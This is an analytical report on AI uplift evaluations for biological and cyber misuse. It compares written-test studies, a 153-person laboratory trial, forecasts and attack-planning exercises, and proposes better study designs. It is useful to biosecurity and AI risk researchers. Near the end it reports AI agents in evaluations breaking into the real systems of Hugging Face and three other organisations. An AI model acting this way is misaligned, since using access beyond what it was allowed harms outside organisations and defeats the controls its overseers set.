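| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 4 hours | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three coding tasks | 5 hours | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology (a design problem in six parts) | 13 hours | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

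The eighth set, World Class Biology, had short-answer questions with a limit of six hours each. Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets.

Zhang and colleagues write that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

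The exception was Long-Form Virology, on which the two groups did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suggest that participants therefore had to read the paper rather than search for it, and that models helped less with reading. If so, part of the uplift on the other sets came from models helping people find information.

#### Whether the novices beat the experts

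Experts had taken four of the task sets without language models, and novices with models outscored them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the three multiple-choice tests for which the table gives expert scores. The novices entered their best guess every 30 minutes, so their first recorded answers would make a fairer comparison. The extra time probably mattered, because novices with models scored higher over time on most of the sets. Novices without models hardly improved, but experts might have gained more from another hour.

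The novices' leads over the experts are also small given the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues used 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and gave each to two participants. If one participant had models and the other didn't, the 27.7 per cent score for novices with models comes from about 60 answers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 16 to 39 per cent. The experts' 22.2 per cent is well inside that interval. The experts' scores are also well inside the novices' intervals on the Human Pathogen test, where the novices were ahead, and the Molecular Biology test, where they were behind. The novices' rise from 5.1 per cent without models to 27.7 per cent with them is far too big to be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that models helped novices, but on these tests it supports only the claim that models brought them somewhere near the experts' scores,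 rather than above them.

#### Models that did better without the novices

The best model alone usually outscored novices who used models. Zhang and colleagues think the novices often trusted the models too little. Many tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers. A novice who can't judge a virology answer will often make it worse by changing it.

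On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Only one participant answered each of the 18 questions, so a few leaked answers or a little luck would be enough to produce the novices' lead.

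Results on the coding tasks suggest that a model can do much more than novices get it to do. Neither group of novices scored any points on one of the three tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, but Chan and colleagues report that in the benchmark's original study, every model tested as an agent with software tools beat the median expert on all three.

### Whether a score means the same thing with a model's help

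Zhang and colleagues conclude that people with little experience can now do tasks that once took years of training. That conclusion holds only if a novice's score with a model means the same thing as an expert's score without one.

Psychometricians say a test has measurement invariance if two people with the same level of the construct can expect the same scores, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against judging AI systems by tests made for humans, treats invariance as necessary for comparing scores between populations. It compares people's and language models' answers to a personality questionnaire and finds that the items relate to one another differently in the two groups. *Position* argues that either the questionnaire is flawed or personality in a language model, if it exists at all, is a different thing from personality in a person.

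A personality questionnaire has no right answers, whereas a correct answer about a failed experiment is correct whoever gives it. The difficulty with misuse tasks lies in what a correct answer implies about the person's other abilities. In a simple model of a test,

score = starting level + slope × expertise + error

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices without models score about 5 and virologists without models score about 22. If expertise is coded as 0 for a novice and 1 for a virologist, the starting level is about 5 and the slope is about 17. With models, the starting level rises to about 28, but the slope is unknown because Zhang and colleagues did not test any experts with models. The table shows two possibilities, using invented scores for virologists with models.

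| | Without models | With models, if they replace expertise | With models, if they add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| Virologist | 22 | 28 | 45 |
| Slope | 17 | 0 | 17 |

If models replace expertise, the score no longer distinguishes virologists from novices once everyone has a model. If models add to expertise, the score still reflects expertise among people with models, but a score of 28 indicates a novice with a model or someone better than the average virologist without one. Scores can be compared across the two conditions only if they rise with expertise at the same rate and from the same starting level, and neither case meets both requirements. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with either case.

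An experiment could distinguish them by randomly assigning both novices and virologists to work with or without models. Both columns may be wrong. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and expect specialists to gain mostly speed and breadth. In that case, the slope would be steep at the bottom of the scale and flatter at the top.

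Investigators can also compare how hard each question is for people with and without models. If the questions that either group finds hard are easy for the other, the two groups' scores probably reflect different things. There is reason to expect this in cyber tests, since AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

### The case for judging person and model together

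Someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is can object that the difference between experts and novices doesn't matter, because an attacker who succeeds with a model's help does as much damage as one who succeeds through years of study. On this view, researchers should measure what the person and the model can do together, not how much expertise the person has. Zhang and colleagues designed their study to measure this combined ability.

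For estimating risk, comparing novices with and without a model is more useful than comparing novices with experts, because it shows directly what the model adds. Investigators still need evidence that the results extrapolate beyond the test. It is also harder to draw conclusions from a popular piece of evidence, a novice with a model matching a virologist's score. People find this worrying because they know what virologists can do, but a virologist's ability to do dangerous work also depends on things the test leaves out, such as practised hands and a sense of when an experiment is going wrong. These by-products of experience, which make it harder to establish what a test measures, are what makes the expert's score alarming, and a novice doesn't acquire them by reaching the same score with a model.

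Novices with models, for example, were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely sure of an answer. Such a mistake affects only one question on a written test, but it could waste weeks of work in a real project, and the novice might never find out what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, for users with different levels of expertise. Hong and colleagues have tested the physical part in a laboratory.

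What a person and a model can do together also changes with each new model, and the person may come to contribute almost nothing. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only an objective. AISI thought a person steering the models might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

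An experienced hacker and a complete beginner might do equally well if each gave such a model the same objective. Finding no gap between experts and novices would be a reason to doubt a test of surgeons, but here the test could be working properly, and the result could mean that the attack no longer requires an expert.

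## From simulated misuse tasks to real attacks

On written questions about virology experiments, novices with language models scored about as well as virologists without them. To conclude that models bring such people closer to carrying out a biological attack, a risk assessor has to accept several further claims:

1. Virologists outscore novices on the questions because they are more skilled at laboratory work.
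2. A lack of this skill is what stops people who want to carry out an attack.
3. A novice who reaches a virologist's score with a model can do in practice what the virologist can do.
4. People who do well on separate exercises would also do well in a whole operation, with materials to obtain and police to avoid.

An expert–novice comparison provides evidence only for the first of the four claims, so the other three need separate evidence. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, would be 41 per cent sure of all four. The argument still deserves consideration, because the claims can be partly true and a government might act on a much lower probability if the possible harm is an epidemic.

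### Written questions and laboratory skill

The virologists may have done better on written questions partly because they knew the technical vocabulary, and written questions don't test physical skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

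The best argument for written tests is that they can rule out a danger. A model that can't answer questions about a failed experiment is unlikely to help a novice rescue one. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that until recently developers could point to models scoring below experts as evidence of low risk. That reasoning was sound for the same reason that finding no difference between experts and novices can be strong evidence against a surgical simulator. Models now outscore the experts, so the tests can no longer provide that reassurance, and a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety.

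### What has held attackers back

The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that skill is not the main obstacle to biological attacks. The Japanese cult, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the biological programme failed, although its leader had done graduate work in virology. The cult also had money, premises and several years, and its chemists produced a weapon that killed people.

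Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about state programmes, which employed far more specialists. She argues that specialists' practical knowledge was hard to pass on, and that progress depended on stable teams and on managers who let people work together. If she is right, a novice who acquired one virologist's skill would still lack much of what a programme needs.

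These cases are few, and historians who already know that a programme failed can always find reasons for the failure. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 may be a counterexample. The FBI attributed them to a single scientist at an Army laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the material came from. If the FBI was right, one expert with access to a well-equipped laboratory carried out a deadly attack alone.

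The main obstacle probably differs between attackers. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information and troubleshooting help from AI but to remain limited by their own expertise and physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they are better able to act on information. Insiders can get past checks on access to materials. A test of novices working alone is therefore most relevant to lone attackers, who may be the least capable.

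According to a recent analysis that Chan and colleagues also describe, the difficulty of acquiring hands-on knowledge is overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance removes one obstacle, but researchers have to test in a laboratory whether novices can follow it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest such study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After four hours of training in using language models, 77 were randomly assigned to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,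 with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

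The tasks were harmless but together represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core workflow was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks tested pipetting and measuring RNA.

| Task | Internet only, per cent successful | With models, per cent successful | Ratio (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
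| Growing human cells | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core workflow. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

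Suppose a risk assessor thought it equally likely that models triple the odds and that they make no difference. Learning only that the result was not significant would lower her probability of a tripling from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent. If she had instead been comparing a doubling with no difference, her probability of a doubling would fall only to about 40 per cent. The model group did slightly worse, which is somewhat stronger evidence against either effect than a non-significant result alone.

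Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. They take the upper limit of the interval as evidence against a very large effect, although five tasks are a small sample for generalizing to others.

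The figure of 1.42 applies to one task, not to a whole project. If models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three tasks, and success on one were unrelated to success on the others, they would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But the pooled analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the core workflow (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

Models seem to have helped people get started. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the model group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Still, someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given sixteen.

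### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 77 included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Group | Predicted completion, internet only | Predicted completion, with models |
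|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 17 virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off. The differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this may be partly chance. But people who have done these procedures for years may forget how hard they were to learn. If so, virologists may be poor judges of how novices will do at laboratory work, even if they are good at it themselves. This matters because researchers have no real attacks to study, so they often ask experts to judge how likely a novice's plan is to work.

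### Prior experience and the missing experts

Hong and colleagues did not test a group of experts. The closest they came to an expert comparison was lowering the pass mark for producing the virus to match what their own staff had achieved, which they did before they knew which participants were in which group. So nobody knows what share of experienced molecular biologists would have completed the core workflow in the same eight weeks, with the same inventory and no instructions. If nearly all of them would have, the low completion rates reflect the novices' lack of skill, but if only a third would have, the rates partly reflect the time limit, the supplied materials or bad luck.

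Because the trial used random assignment, it could measure what models add for novices without including experts. But experts are needed to connect its results to claims about expert-level ability.

Prior biology experience didn't predict who succeeded at growing cells. For each standard deviation of experience, the odds of success were multiplied by 1.02 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). Experience may still matter, because the participants hardly differed in it. They averaged under 5 on a 30-point experience scale, whereas an experienced molecular biologist might score 25, more than four standard deviations higher. If the relationship stayed the same across the scale, the upper limit of 1.43 would make that person's odds of success more than four times the average participant's. Studies of residents in the same year have the same problem of restricted range.

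Non-verbal reasoning did predict success. Each additional standard deviation on a visual puzzle test multiplied the odds of success by 1.91 (interval 1.24 to 2.94), enough to raise a 62 per cent chance to about 76. Hong and colleagues gave this test at the end, so people who had dropped out didn't take it. The result suggests that novices' success at growing cells depended partly on general problem-solving ability. In an expert–novice comparison, that ability would be a rival explanation for the gap, because scientists have been through years of academic selection. The finding is also useful for estimating risk, because it helps identify which novices are likely to succeed.

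### Why the written and laboratory results are hard to compare

Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly improved novices' performance on written and coding tasks. Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit in the laboratory, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from non-science backgrounds, and 47 with a science or engineering background who could program | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields |
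| Models | Leading models from the first half of 2025, with safeguards | Many of the same models without safety classifiers, plus GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August |
| Tasks | Written answers and code, with up to 13 hours per task | Physical work over eight weeks |
| Comparison | The same people with and without models on written questions, different people on the longer tasks | Different people throughout |
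| Main result | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely |

Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is an odds ratio, so comparing it directly with Hong and colleagues' 1.42 exaggerates the difference between the studies. Converted to a ratio of accuracies, Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with Hong and colleagues' 0.74 to 2.62. The difference is probably real, but this comparison can't show which feature of the studies caused it.

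Better models are unlikely to explain why one study found a larger benefit, since both studies used many of the same models. Safeguards are also unlikely to explain it, because only the study with the larger benefit had them, and nearly 90 per cent of its participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The most obvious difference between the studies is their tasks, but Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing written and laboratory estimates.

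The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that a novice who matches a virologist's written score with a model's help can do what the virologist does. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and an expert would have caught some of these errors. The model group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to submit a correct one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what a person's hands should be doing.

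METR points out that a trial measures what the participants get out of a model, which may be less than a determined attacker would get with more practice. The participants in this trial were only starting to learn to use the models. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use alone would have helped.

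### A pilot study at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

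A difference at least this large in the model's favour would arise by chance about 26 per cent of the time, so it is very weak evidence. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a question to the model. The results after a second attempt are unclear too, because the paper reports three successes out of five for the internet group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

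The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. An earlier version of the model, which could use video and sound, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because the people taking it don't use the equipment.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a model can't add much if most people succeed anyway. But a task can also be so hard that almost nobody succeeds even with AI, as nearly happened with the core workflow in the Boston trial. The best task is one that a fair number of people could complete with AI but few could complete without it, and researchers would have to try tasks out on people first to find it.

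### From separate exercises to a whole operation

Even the Boston trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one project. The researchers caution against concluding that anyone who passed could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

In a long operation, a modest chance of failure at each stage adds up to a large chance of failure overall. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of eight stages, the chance of getting through all eight is 17 per cent. A model that made one stage certain to succeed would raise this only to 21 per cent, while one that raised every stage to 90 per cent would raise it to 43 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a large improvement on one exercise can matter less than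 a small improvement on all of them.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write attack plans covering everything from obtaining materials to avoiding capture. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course. One group used only a search engine, another used a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan estimated the chance that each stage, and the attack as a whole, would succeed.

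In all four domains, model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over plans made with a search engine only for radiological weapons. Reaching an expert's standard is evidently different from improving on what people could already do, and risk depends on that improvement.

This study comes closer to a whole attack than the laboratory trials, but nobody carried out the plans, so the criterion is experts' estimates rather than observed success. Using separate panels to judge the science and the practical side was sensible, but nobody can check whether plans the panels gave a 30 per cent chance would succeed 30 per cent of the time. The virologists' forecasts for the Boston trial suggest that such estimates could be far too high, although judging a written plan is a different task from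 predicting how a group of students will perform.

Very hard planning exercises can fail to distinguish between people. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't have shown what either model adds beyond a search engine.

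Real attackers have advantages over trial participants. They can take years, choose the approach that suits them and try again after a failure. If each of twenty people had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64 per cent. A low success rate in a trial is therefore reassuring only if few people try. However, most of those twenty would also have to avoid being caught during their failed attempts.

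### No attacks to check the scores against

Researchers have compared scores on hazard perception tests with crashes, but biological attacks are too rare for them to do the same with misuse tasks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Before the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, or about one such outbreak every 330 years. The estimate includes laboratory accidents, so deliberate attacks on this scale would be rarer still. Smaller attacks are more common but still too rare for researchers to calculate a correlation with test scores.

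Parry and colleagues used the forecasts to examine how much a laboratory result should change estimates of risk. After the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices with models completed the core workflow, against 5 per cent of those without, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

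The forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. This seems reasonable, since better laboratory skill would leave the other obstacles in place and have little effect on accidents at existing laboratories. But it is an extrapolation, and agreement among forecasters doesn't validate it. Their estimates became more alike after they saw the results and one another's answers, which could mean they had learned something or had conformed to the group.

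### Cyber attacks, where outcomes exist

Criminals break into computer networks every day, and investigators can often reconstruct what they did. In principle, researchers can therefore compare test results with real outcomes.

Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison between simulated and real attacks. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents were involved. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that were set up wrongly.

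These incidents are much better evidence of extrapolation than an expert–novice gap is. They show that AI agents can break into real organisations' systems, not just simulated ones, but not how closely success in a simulation predicts success outside it. That would require a count of failed attempts, and results for models that did badly in the simulation as well as for those that did well.

The incidents also provide little evidence about human novices, because the agents did the work without one. A novice who wanted to repeat it would need an equally capable model and a way past its safeguards. The risk in cyber attacks may therefore depend more on who can give an unrestricted model an objective than on how much a model improves a novice's performance.

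Biology has not reached that point because someone still has to do physical work, but the human share is shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA from instructions that an OpenAI model had written. The Boston trial measured what novices could do by hand, so its results would be a poor guide to what someone with an automated laboratory could do.

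### Studies that would test the inference

The simplest improvement would be to add experienced researchers to a laboratory trial of novices and randomly assign both groups to work with or without models. This would show whether the tasks measure laboratory skill and how close models bring novices to experts. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed, so extra participants might add relatively little to the Boston trial's $1.9 million cost.

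The expert–novice gap would again take far fewer participants to detect than an effect of models on novices. If 60 per cent of experts and 6.6 per cent of novices completed the core workflow, a dozen or so people per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting that models had doubled the novices' rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 novices per group. A trial that reported only the expert–novice gap would look convincing but would not show whether models help novices, which is the more important question.

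Researchers should also recruit people with intermediate levels of skill, such as students with a few months in a laboratory and technicians with a few years. Then they could see whether success rises steadily with experience and who gains most from a model. METR considers studies of expert teams essential but harder to run, partly because success in new research is difficult to define. Until someone runs them, trials of novices will provide little evidence about the organised groups and insiders who may pose the greater threat.

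Researchers could test whether performance on separate tasks carries over to a whole operation by having participants take a harmless project from start to finish, including planning, ordering permitted materials and recovering from mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting people attempt later stages even if they fail earlier ones, so that researchers can see where models help. One trial could do both by letting people who fail a stage continue with supplied material, but counting the project as completed only for those who finish without it. Such a study would also train its participants, so researchers would have to choose a project that teaches skills of little use for causing harm.

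Before the laboratory work begins, participants could take the written tests developers use, with and without a model. If written scores predicted laboratory success among people with similar experience, that would provide much of the support the tests now lack. If model-assisted scores predicted that success less well than unassisted ones, a novice's score with a model would not mean the same as an expert's score without one.

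Investigators should register their predictions in advance, including how well they expect the experts to do and which results would lead them to stop relying on a written test. METR suggests running laboratory trials about every six months to check the written tests that developers use in between. Each trial would add one comparison between a generation of models' written scores and its effect in the laboratory, so even that pace would produce only about ten comparisons in five years. Parry and colleagues have already recorded predictions for a repeat of the trial, and their median forecaster expects 7 per cent of novices with models to complete the core workflow if it is repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.
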